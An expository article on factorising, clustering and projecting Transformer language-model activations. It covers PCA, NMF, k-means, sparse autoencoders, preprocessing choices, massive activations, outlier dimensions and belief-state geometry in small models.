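# Factorising, clustering and projecting the hidden representations of Transformer language models

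## What is being analysed, and what do the methods have in common?

A Transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. For each piece, it computes a long list of numbers at every stage of processing. These lists carry information about grammar, meaning and the upcoming output, but a single number in a list may not mean anything on its own. Researchers therefore collect many lists in a table and use statistical methods to look for patterns across them.

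The practice is older than the Transformer. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to the internal states of a small recurrent network and traced their path as the network processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers now also use independent component analysis, non-negative and sparse factorisation, clustering, and projections fitted to labelled examples. These methods often return different patterns from the same table of representations, largely because of the algebra they share.

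### From text to a table of numbers

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The length d stays the same across layers and is several thousand in large models. The vector the model computes for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer.

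Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block gathers information from other positions in the text (in models of the GPT type, only from the token itself and those before it), and this is how context enters a token's vector. The MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, then transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector and do not overwrite it. If h is the hidden state that enters a layer and m is the state between the two blocks, the state h⁺ that leaves the layer follows from

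m = h + Attn(h)

h⁺ = m + MLP(m)

where Attn(h) also depends on the states of the earlier tokens. Following the additions back to the start, the hidden state at any layer equals the token's embedding plus everything that the blocks have added up to that point. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

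The equations leave out a normalisation step. Modern models rescale the vector before each block (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). This gives all vectors the same length, apart from a learned scaling of each coordinate, so a table of normalised vectors lacks most of the information about length found in a table of raw hidden states.

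Researchers also collect activations inside the MLP block. The block multiplies m by a matrix W₁, which usually makes the vector several times longer, applies a simple function g to each number separately, and multiplies by a matrix W₂ to return to d numbers:

MLP(m) = g(mW₁)W₂

The outputs of g are the MLP activations, and each position in that longer vector is a neuron. Without g, one could rotate the intermediate vector by an orthogonal matrix O and then undo the rotation without changing the output, because mW₁OOᵀW₂ equals mW₁W₂, so no set of axes would be better than any other. Since g acts on each coordinate separately, it breaks this symmetry, and Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own. No such function acts on the residual stream, so a meaningful direction there can in principle point anywhere. Researchers usually describe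 this difference by saying that MLP activations have a "privileged basis" and the residual stream does not.

Neurons can be hard to interpret even in a privileged basis. Many respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and because of it they also search for directions in the MLP activations.

Hidden states in the residual stream can be positive or negative, but MLP activations in the original Transformer are never negative because its function g, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. Many later models use functions that allow negative values, such as SwiGLU in Meta's Llama 3. The signs of the values determine which factorisations an analyst can apply without first altering the data.

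To build the table, the analyst runs texts through the model, picks a layer and a place within it, samples n tokens and writes each token's vector as one row. The result is the activation matrix X, with n rows and d columns. For MLP activations, d is the number of neurons. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) describes a study of the chess-playing network AlphaZero that used 10,000 board positions with 64 squares each. Each square supplied one row of 256 numbers, so the matrix had 640,000 rows and 256 columns.

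The choice of tokens affects which distinctions the methods find. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, studied an image-captioning system built on the language model OPT-6.7B. To find distinctions among uses of a single word, such as "dog", they kept only the hidden states from which the model produced that word. In a sample of all tokens from ordinary text, much coarser differences would have dominated. The methods ignore the order of the rows, so a token's position in its text has no effect unless the model has encoded it in the activation.

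### One form for most of the methods

Most of the methods approximate the activation matrix in the same way:

X ≈ 1μᵀ + CD

Here μ is a vector of d numbers, the offset, and 1 is a column of n ones, so 1μᵀ repeats the offset in every row. The matrix D has k rows of length d, each of which is a vector called a component. The matrix C has n rows and k columns and holds the coefficients, the amount of each component in each activation. Each row of the formula approximates one token's activation as the offset, plus some amount of component 1, plus some amount of component 2, and so on up to component k. Researchers also call the components atoms, features or concept vectors, and the coefficients codes, scores or loadings.

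The usual aim is to minimise the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of X and those of 1μᵀ + CD. The methods differ in the constraints they place on C and D. *Generalized Low Rank Models* (Udell, Horn and colleagues, 2014) treats principal component analysis, non-negative factorisation, k-means and several sparse methods as members of one family, an idea it traces back to work from 2001. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) applies the same scheme to neural networks.

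| Method | Constraint | Usual offset μ | What a component is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Components are orthogonal and of length one; coefficients are uncorrelated | Mean of the rows | A direction of large spread |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Coefficients of different components are as statistically independent as possible | Mean of the rows | A vector whose amount varies independently of the others |
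| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative entries in C or D | Zero | A non-negative part that can only add |
| Semi-NMF | No negative entries in C | Zero | A vector of any sign that can only add |
| k-means clustering | Each row of C holds a single one and otherwise zeros | Zero | The centroid (mean) of a cluster |
| Sparse dictionary, including the sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Few non-zero coefficients in each row of C | Zero or learned | One member of a large set, few of which are active at once |

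ICA fits the form, but its standard algorithm, FastICA, searches for independent coefficients rather than the usual small error. Some methods, such as mixtures of factor analysers, don't fit the form because they give each region of the space its own offset and components. *Archetypal analysis*, which *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) lists alongside the methods in the table, is closely related to them. It requires each component to be a weighted average of actual activations, and each reconstruction to be a weighted average of the components.

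The offset separates PCA from truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), two methods that people often treat as one. SVD is the matrix operation behind PCA. *Decomposing signals in components (matrix factorization problems)*, part of the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, explains that PCA subtracts the mean of each column before the SVD, whereas truncated SVD works on the matrix as it stands. Hänni and colleagues suggest thinking of the mean as a component that every activation contains in the same amount, so that PCA decomposes only what remains.

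Constraints make the reconstruction less accurate. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no set of k components can rebuild a matrix with a smaller squared error than the top k directions of its SVD. PCA therefore has the lowest error of any method in the table with the same k and the mean as offset. This guarantees PCA the highest share of explained variance on any data, so a high share is not evidence that it has found the directions the model uses.

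Fel and colleagues found that NMF and k-means reconstructed activations less accurately than PCA but gave more repeatable components. They factorised the last-layer activations of three image classifiers, for ten classes of images with 16,000 images each. On the classifier ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. They then repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images and scored how much the components changed, with lower scores meaning less change. The scores were 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. These are image models, analysed one class at a time, so the figures do not carry over to language models, but the trade-off follows from the methods' constraints and can arise in any model.

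Each constraint also rules out certain descriptions. K-means assigns each token to only one cluster, so it cannot faithfully describe an activation that combines two concepts. PCA permits negative amounts, which are hard to interpret if a concept can only be present or absent. (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi overlook PCA when they describe the coefficients of all such methods as non-negative in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025).) NMF avoids negative amounts but needs data without negative entries. Parekh and colleagues used semi-NMF because their hidden states had both positive and negative entries.

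The methods also differ in how many components they can return. Hänni and colleagues sort them by whether they suit a model with at most d features or one with more. PCA can return at most d components. Sparse dictionaries usually have more than d, on the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions but uses only a few for any one token. Raising k by one leaves PCA's earlier components unchanged, whereas NMF may return an entirely new set.

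### Why the data do not fix the components

Take any invertible matrix R with k rows and k columns. Because R⁻¹R is the identity matrix,

CD = (CR⁻¹)(RD)

Replacing D with RD and C with CR⁻¹ changes the components and coefficients but not their product, so the squared error and explained variance also stay the same. Starting from this fact, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) ask in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* when a factorisation has only one solution.

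Suppose that one component marks French text and another marks a formal style. Any activation that is a weighted sum of these two components is also a weighted sum of "French plus formal" and "French minus formal", with different coefficients. Both pairs therefore fit the data equally well, even if a person would find the first pair easier to name. The offset μ is not uniquely determined either, because one can add any combination of the components to it and subtract the same amounts from the coefficients.

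Udell and colleagues note, however, that apart from ties between singular values, all best solutions to the unconstrained problem differ only by such a matrix R, so they span the same k-dimensional subspace and only the axes inside it remain open. *Solving Non-identifiable Latent Feature Models* (2018) states more generally that if the product CD has rank k, every other pair of factors with the same product and the same k arises from some R. With more components than dimensions, the product cannot have rank k, and the factors are even less constrained. Even for a fixed D, infinitely many sets of coefficients then rebuild the same activation, so methods with large dictionaries need a rule such as sparsity to choose among them.

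Constraints exclude most choices of R. Requiring components to be orthogonal and of length one still permits any rotation within the subspace. PCA also requires the coefficients to be uncorrelated, which leaves only the order and signs of the components open, provided that no two components have the same variance. If two variances are nearly equal, a small change in the sample can rotate the two components into each other, which may explain part of the instability that Fel and colleagues measured. Non-negativity excludes every R that would produce a negative entry, which leaves a single solution in some datasets and a range of solutions in others. The components can usually still be reordered and rescaled, which Fu and colleagues regard as harmless in most applications.

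PCA gives a unique answer for almost any table, even when the factors that produced the table are not orthogonal, so a unique answer is not necessarily correct. The components match the model's own building blocks only if the constraint matches how the model combines them. This is an assumption about the model, and a good fit cannot confirm it. In practice, some constraints do not give a unique answer. Rocchi and colleagues point out that small changes in the sparsity, size or initialisation of an SAE can lead to very different components with similar error.

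### Six points on two rays

For example, suppose a model has two concepts and expresses each at strengths one, two and three. The first concept produces the two-dimensional activations (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), which lie on a horizontal ray from the origin, and the second produces (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), which lie on a diagonal one. A successful analysis of these six activations would return the directions (1,0) and (1,1).

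SVD without centring returns the directions (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85). The first runs between the two rays and accounts for 87% of the total squared length of the points. The second must be at a right angle to the first. Neither lies along a ray, so the point (1,0), a pure case of one concept, is represented as a mixture of 0.85 of the first component and −0.53 of the second. PCA subtracts the mean, (2,1), and its leading component is (0.38, 0.92), which is much closer to the vertical but still doesn't lie along either ray.

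NMF can rebuild all six points exactly with the components (1,0) and (1,1), or with (1,0) and (0,1). The point (2,2) is two units of the diagonal in the first solution and two units of each axis in the second. The matrix R that converts the first pair of components into the second has the rows (1,0) and (−1,1). There are many more solutions, because only one component has to lie along the horizontal, and the other can point anywhere from the diagonal to the vertical without producing a negative coefficient. Which solution an NMF program returns depends on its starting values and settings.

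k-means with two clusters does not recover the rays either. Splitting the points by ray gives centroids at (2,0) and (2,2) and a squared error of 6. Moving (1,1) to the horizontal group gives centroids at (1.75, 0.25) and (2.5, 2.5) and an error of only 4.5, so k-means prefers this split. It groups points by distance, and (1,1) is close to (1,0) even though the two express different concepts.

A sparse method that allows one active component per point does recover the rays, because the points happen to satisfy that rule and no other pair of directions can rebuild them under it. If the data also included (3,1), which is two units of (1,0) plus one unit of (1,1), one active component per point would no longer be enough. Reconstruction error can't show whether a method has recovered the rays, because SVD and both versions of NMF fit the six points perfectly, as would any two non-parallel directions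 without further constraints.

### What labels, interventions and weights add

Labels can also resolve the ambiguity. The analyst chooses a property beforehand, labels the activations that have it, and looks for the direction that separates them from the rest. Fel and colleagues describe an early version, the concept activation vector of Kim and colleagues, which is the vector perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier trained to tell examples of a concept from random examples. A simpler version takes the difference in means, the direction from the average activation of one class to that of the other.

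In the six-point example, labelling the points by ray gives class means of (2,0) and (2,2), which differ by (0,2). This vertical direction separates the classes perfectly, because the horizontal points all score zero on it and the diagonal points all score above zero. But it is neither of the two rays used to build the points. A direction that separates two classes need not be one that the model adds to represent either class. Labels also limit the search to properties that someone thought to label. For this reason, Rocchi and colleagues treat the labelled concepts they use to judge SAEs as a partial reference, not as ground truth.

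A probe is a classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use with an intervention, in which they change an activation while the model is processing a text and measure the effect on its output. Steering is an intervention intended to push the output towards a concept by adding a vector to the activations or moving them towards that vector.

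Interventions give stronger evidence than a fit to recorded activations, but they do not show that a representation is unique. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a model declines to answer a request. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that moves a model towards or away from refusing, but other structures may have a similar effect, so the finding does not show that this direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

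All of these methods work on activations, which depend on the texts that the analyst runs through the model. Researchers also factorise the model's weight matrices, such as W₁ and W₂ above, which stay fixed once training ends. The SVD of a weight matrix gives the input directions that the matrix amplifies most and the output directions it maps them to. The SVD of an activation matrix gives the directions along which a particular sample of activations is largest. These directions can be very different, because a layer may strongly amplify a direction that rarely occurs in ordinary text, and activations may spread widely along a direction that the next matrix shrinks almost to zero.

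## How do sampling, scaling and outliers change the result?

Before running any method, the analyst chooses which activations to collect and whether to shift or rescale them. These choices have unusually large effects in language models because a few dimensions and tokens can have values thousands of times larger than the rest. Methods that minimise squared error fit the largest values first, so the leading component may describe a few extreme values and very little of the text.

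### Which activations go into the table

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ran three small models on documents from a general text collection, cut each document at 1,024 tokens and drew one million token positions at random for each model. Each activation still reflected the preceding text in its document. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) used a much narrower sample, taking only the last-token vector from each of 85 short prompts about contradictions, paradoxes and ordinary situations.

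In a random sample, a rare concept adds almost nothing to the squared error. Keeping one position per prompt removes the differences between words and positions, so the differences between prompts are easier to see. It also discards anything the model computed at earlier tokens and did not carry forward, and it leaves few rows to analyse. After centring, Lee's 85 activations span at most 84 of the model's 2,560 dimensions, so 84 components would explain all of their variance whatever the prompts were about.

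Some analysts average the activations over each text, which gives one row per text. This largely removes word-level detail. If tokens vary independently, averaging 100 of them divides the variance by 100, while a property that all the tokens share, such as the language of the text, is unchanged. A single token with a huge activation can also distort the averages. If the first token of every text has the value 3,000 in some dimension, it adds 30 to the average of a 100-token text but only 3 to that of a 1,000-token text. The leading component of these averages may therefore track text length.

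Ferrando and colleagues describe findings that the length of residual-stream vectors grows exponentially with depth in several models. Late layers will therefore dominate a table that pools raw activations from all layers.

It also matters where in the layer the vectors are taken from, because a block's output doesn't include what earlier blocks added to the residual stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces extreme values in Llama 2 7B to one early MLP block, the fourth of the model's 64 attention and MLP blocks. The values stay in the residual stream until block 62 cancels them by adding their opposites. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same dimensions. An analyst would therefore find the extreme values in the residual stream at a middle layer but not in the outputs of that layer's blocks. Using the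 vector inside the MLP block does not reliably avoid them, because *House of Cards* (2024) traces the extreme values back to that vector.

Software can also change, without warning, the point in the model where hidden states are read. For the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the Hugging Face library returns the hidden state after the final normalisation. Liu and Han used the raw block output instead, to keep that layer comparable with the others.

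### Centring and the narrow cone

Hidden states of unrelated tokens often point in similar directions, as if they occupied a narrow cone. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at a right angle. In 2018 Mu and Viswanath proposed subtracting the common mean and a few leading principal components from word vectors. In 2019 Ethayarajh described anisotropy in the context-dependent vectors of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2.

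A shared mean is enough to make activations cluster in a cone around one direction. Suppose every activation is the sum of one common vector with squared length 9 and an individual vector with squared length 1 in a random direction. Two such activations have a dot product of about 9 and squared lengths of about 10, so their cosine similarity is about 0.9. Subtracting the mean reduces this similarity to about zero.

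Centring leaves the difference between any two activations unchanged, but it moves the zero point. In a ReLU model, a neuron that is off has an activation of zero. Centring turns that zero into a negative number that differs from neuron to neuron, so NMF no longer applies. The mean also depends on the sample. If 90% of the tokens are French and each contains one unit of a "French" component, centring changes the amounts to 0.1 for French tokens and −0.9 for the others, so the component looks like a marker of non-French text.

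Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, use "anisotropy" for a different quantity, the share of the total squared length that lies along the leading SVD direction of the uncentred matrix. They prove that a single token can push this share close to 1. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation, S the summed squared length of all the others, and α the fraction of S that lies along the first token's direction. Then

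share ≥ (M + αS) / (M + S)

The leading SVD direction captures at least as much squared length as any other direction. The first token's direction captures M + αS, so this is a lower bound for the leading direction. In a text of 1,024 tokens where the first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, the leading direction's share is at least 10,000/11,023, or 91%, even if α is zero. The share is this high even if the other 1,023 activations point evenly in all directions and form no cone.

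An intervention supports this explanation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first MLP block of Llama 3 8B adds to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker placed at the start of the input in many models. They then measured the entropy of the squared singular values, which is low when one direction dominates. The entropy normally drops to 0.02 bits in this model, but after the removal it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits.

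### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the hidden state with unusually large values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first identifying them in GPT-2 in 2021. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported a few in six models of the BERT family and showed that disabling them, which changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters, seriously harmed performance. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) counted dimensions whose values ever exceeded 6 in magnitude and found 20 to 60 among the 1,280 in a typical layer.

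A massive activation is a single extreme entry in the table. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual definition, which is an entry with a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude of the entries. Massive activations also occur in a few fixed dimensions, but only for a few tokens, mostly the first token of a text and delimiters such as full stops.

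A high-variance dimension and an outlier token can each dominate PCA, but they need different remedies. In the first case, a hidden state has 768 uncorrelated dimensions, 767 with a variance of 1 and one with a variance of 800. The total variance is 1,567, so the first principal component accounts for 800/1,567, or 51%. After the analyst scales every dimension to unit variance, each direction accounts for 1/768, or 0.13%. In the second case, all 768 dimensions have a variance of 1, except that the first token of every 1,024 has the value 3,000 in one of them. The table below gives the largest direction's share of the variance in both cases, for a very large sample with Gaussian values.

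| Preparation | One dimension with variance 800 | One value of 3,000 per 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 51% | 92% |
| Dropping first tokens, then centring | 51% | 0.13% |
| Dividing each vector by its length, then centring | 35% | 0.23% |
| Centring, then scaling each dimension to unit variance | 0.13% | 0.13% |

Per-dimension scaling gives the lowest figure in both columns, but it can lose information. In the second case, the extreme values raise the standard deviation of their dimension to about 94, so scaling divides every ordinary token's value there by about 94 and nearly erases it. Dropping the first tokens before scaling avoids this loss. Scaling also magnifies dimensions that barely vary, even if their small differences are meaningless. Whitening gives every direction a variance of one, not only every coordinate, so PCA can no longer find a direction of largest variance.

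Dividing a vector by its length shrinks a massive activation but does not recover the information that distinguishes its token from others. Sun and colleagues found that the affected tokens become nearly identical after normalisation, with cosine similarities approaching 1, because a few huge entries in almost fixed ratios make up nearly the whole vector. First tokens from unrelated texts would then form a tight cluster regardless of their content, which is a good reason to drop them.

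Dropping position zero may not remove every massive activation. *House of Cards* reports that the first token does not always trigger them in Mistral-7B, and that adding a BOS token moves them from the first delimiter to the BOS token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found them on numerals such as "0" and "2" in Llama 2 70B. Listing the longest vectors in the sample is therefore safer than relying on position.

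### Why trained models have them

Recent models still show these effects. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed the extreme first token in models with up to 120 billion parameters. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports massive activations in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, but not in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Some activations in Gemma 3 exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold, so saving them in that format may produce infinities.

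Sun and colleagues worked out how the values arise in models of the Llama type. The MLP block multiplies two linear functions of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. In the affected dimensions the output is approximately

λ(s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a direction that these dimensions share, and λ is a very large number for each of them. A token whose input points along s therefore sets off all of these dimensions together. First tokens do so because they can attend only to themselves, which reduces the attention block to a fixed linear map that turns almost any token towards s. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, but rarely later. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger to a single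 channel in the input to that MLP block.

This mechanism does not explain why training produces outliers along single coordinates. Without a privileged basis in the residual stream, a large feature should spread over many dimensions. Elhage and colleagues tested this expectation by computing kurtosis over the entries of each activation. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. The activations had very heavy tails, but after a random rotation their kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

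The main suspected cause of the outliers is Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, which makes training depend on the coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam by elimination. Heavy tails remained after they replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all axes alike, and rotating a trained model hardly changed its performance, which counts against rounding errors as the cause.

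Caples and Neuhaus then trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which has no such per-weight scaling. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent. They tested only this one very small model, trained on simple children's stories, though they call the result conclusive. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports their conclusion with a variant of Adam that keeps its running estimates in a rotated set of axes, which effectively eliminates the outliers.

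At larger scale, Adam is only part of the explanation. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with the optimiser Muon when Adam still trained the embeddings. Using Muon throughout lowered it to 361. It reached 0.04 only when they combined Muon with a single scaling factor in each normalisation step and an extra projection next to the embeddings. Adam still trained the embeddings in that model.

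Changing a model's architecture can shrink massive activations even when the model is trained with Adam. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with AdamW, a common form of Adam. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard design, 520 when they added a second normalisation at the output of each block, and 153 when they replaced normalisation with a bounded function applied to each entry. Neither change made the model worse at predicting text.

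Adam's role matters for per-dimension scaling because the effect of scaling depends on the choice of axes, whereas PCA gives the same variances however the axes are rotated. Per-dimension scaling removes a dominant direction only if that direction lies close to an axis. In the example with 768 dimensions, suppose the direction with variance 800 were spread evenly over all the coordinates. Every coordinate would then have a variance of about 2, so scaling would divide them all by the same number and the first component would still hold 51% of the variance. Similarly, low kurtosis shows that no axis stands out, but variance can still differ greatly between directions.

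### When the first component is vector length

Lee's study shows that activation length can dominate PCA even when first tokens are excluded. At layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B, the first component of the 85 centred activations accounted for 92.2% of the variance. This component measured the length of each activation, though it could be mistaken for a single strong concept that separates coherent from incoherent statements. Its scores had a correlation of 0.99995 with the activations' lengths, and when Lee scaled every activation to length one and repeated the PCA, the first component's share fell to 26.1%.

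When activations share a direction and differ mainly in how far they extend along it, differences in length account for most of their variance. For example, in the six points (10, ±1), (20, ±1) and (30, ±1), the first coordinate holds 98.5% of the variance and almost equals each point's length. Centring does not change this percentage, because the points remain equally spread out along each coordinate. Dividing each original point by its length leaves nearly all the variance in the second coordinate, which separates the upper points from the lower ones.

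Lee made the check only at layer 12, so vector length may also account for part of the 74.4% of variance that two components explained at layer 18. The problem also affects the SAE results. Lee picked out SAE components as candidate markers of the study's four labels (coherent, contradiction, paradox and underdetermined), and several of the frequently active ones correlated strongly with vector length, with coefficients of up to 0.91 in absolute value.

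One argument for dividing by length is that the model's own blocks read a normalised vector. Liu and Han do it before centring and whitening, partly because it helps their ICA algorithm converge. But the division discards strength, so in the earlier example of six points on two rays, it would merge the three strengths of each concept into one point. It can also create a false dependence between concepts. If two tokens each contain one unit of concept B, and the second also contains ten units of concept A at a right angle to B, the first will have 1 unit of B after division and the second only about 0.1.

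A hidden state's length also affects how much later blocks change its direction. If a block adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to a hidden state of length 10, it turns the state by 5.7 degrees. If the state has length 100, the same addition turns it by only 0.6 degrees.

### The argument against normalising

Normalisation can hide massive activations that a model needs. Owen and colleagues set these activations to zero at the layer where they first appear and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose from 7.26 to 18,441 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers found no clear indicator of which models' predictions would get much worse.

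Replacing the massive activations with their average values, computed separately for first tokens and later ones, left the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B unchanged at 7.26. The model depends on the presence of these values but hardly on their variation from text to text, so they work much like constants. An analyst studying how texts differ can therefore leave the affected tokens out of the table and lose little information, but an analyst studying how the model computes its output needs to account for them.

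It is less clear whether models need massive activations in principle. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that they formed again in small models with a separate, protected channel for the output, and takes this as evidence that they have a function. Sun and colleagues' altered designs predicted text equally well with far smaller values, which suggests that a model can perform that function another way.

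The case for keeping outlier dimensions is stronger, because their values can carry information about individual tokens. Ferrando and colleagues cite work from 2022 which found that the size of these dimensions in a token's representation correlates highly with the token's frequency in the training data. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes them as a way for models to favour frequent tokens. If so, a first component that follows an outlier dimension may reflect word frequency, which is a real property of the text that the model uses. Scaling to unit variance would make that component one of hundreds of minor directions.

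## What does principal component analysis show in hidden states?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a sample of activations varies most. Researchers use it to plot hidden states in two or three dimensions and to estimate how many dimensions a model uses. PCA accurately describes how the activations spread out, but the amount of variation along a direction can be a poor guide to how much that direction affects the model's output.

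### How the method works

The analyst subtracts the mean of each column from the activation matrix X and computes the SVD of the result:

X − 1μᵀ = USVᵀ

The columns of V are the components. S is a diagonal matrix that holds the singular values s₁, s₂ and so on in descending order. The columns of US hold the coefficients, or scores. The variance along component i is

λᵢ = sᵢ² / (n − 1)

and its share of the explained variance is λᵢ divided by the sum of all the λs. To reduce the data to k dimensions, the analyst keeps the first k components and their scores.

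In the earlier example of six points on two rays, the first component, (0.38, 0.92), explains 74% of the variance and the second, (−0.92, 0.38), explains 26%. The point (3,3) has scores of 2.23 and −0.16, so dropping the second component would move it by 0.16. The point (3,0) would move by 1.31, because it lies farther from the mean along the second component.

Eckart and Young showed that the k components together give the smallest squared error, but this does not mean that any individual component has a meaning. Because the components are orthogonal, if a model represents two concepts along directions 60 degrees apart, PCA can return at most one of those directions.

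### Counting dimensions

The participation ratio condenses all the variances into one number:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The ratio is k if k directions have equal variance and the others have none, and close to 1 if one direction holds nearly all the variance. For the six points, it is 1.64.

Other researchers count the components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, such as 95%. Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, use the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. These measures can differ greatly. In the earlier case of 768 uncorrelated dimensions, where one has a variance of 800 and the others have a variance of 1, the participation ratio is 3.8, the effective rank is 52, and 95% of the variance requires 690 components. The participation ratio is low because squaring the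 variances gives the large dimension far more weight than the 767 small ones, whereas the 95% count includes most of the small ones.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that small samples strongly bias the participation ratio, and proposes a corrected estimator. For n Gaussian samples spread evenly over d dimensions, the ratio is roughly nd/(n + d), so 400 samples from 4,096 equal dimensions give about 364. Noise has the opposite effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages each token's vectors over a limited number of contexts, which leaves some random error in every direction and pushes the ratio up towards d. The context-dependent variation behind this error differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so comparing the raw ratios could be misleading.

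Language models have no typical number of PCA dimensions. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) found that the PCA count in Pythia models grows linearly with the length of the hidden state, so it partly reflects the model's width. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared layers and found similar patterns in BERT, Gemma and Llama, but opposite trends in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia.

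### Belief states in small Transformers

A component is easier to interpret if the researcher knows in advance what the model has to represent. Researchers can know this if they train the model on artificial data from a hidden Markov process, a generator that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal predictor receives only the tokens, so it keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities after every token. The set of probabilities is called its belief state.

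Let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. Let T⁽ᶻ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting token z. After token z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (ηT⁽ᶻ⁾1)

where 1 is again a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

The Mess3 process has three states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays put. It then emits the token of its new state with probability α, and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. Suppose x is 0.15 and α is 0.6. If a predictor starts by giving each state a probability of one third, seeing an A changes its probabilities to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). A second A changes them to about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13). If the second token is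 B instead, they become about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

Because the three probabilities sum to one, every belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal inside it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small Transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional final activations to the correct beliefs. The regression found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal. The fractal also appeared in the 80% of the data left out of the fit, but it collapsed to the centre of the triangle when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences.

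Unlike regression, PCA doesn't need the correct beliefs as labels. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) trained one-layer Transformers on Mess3 and applied PCA to their activations for every possible sequence of up to ten tokens. The final activations closely matched the belief fractal. Theory had predicted this shape, so it is unlikely to be one of the curves that PCA can produce by itself.

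The activations between the attention block and the MLP block formed a different fractal. Bayes' rule combines each new token with everything before it, but a single attention block can only add up separate contributions from the tokens. In the trained models, these contributions were multiplied by about 1 − 3x for each step back, or 0.55 when x is 0.15. The MLP block then transformed this fractal into the belief geometry.

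The table shows the cumulative explained variance that Piotrowski and colleagues report for x = 0.15, and the participation ratios that follow from it.

| Position | α | First component | First two | First three | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After attention | 0.2 | 54.1% | 87.7% | 96.7% | 2.4 |
| After attention | 0.6 | 46.5% | 88.9% | 98.6% | 2.5 |
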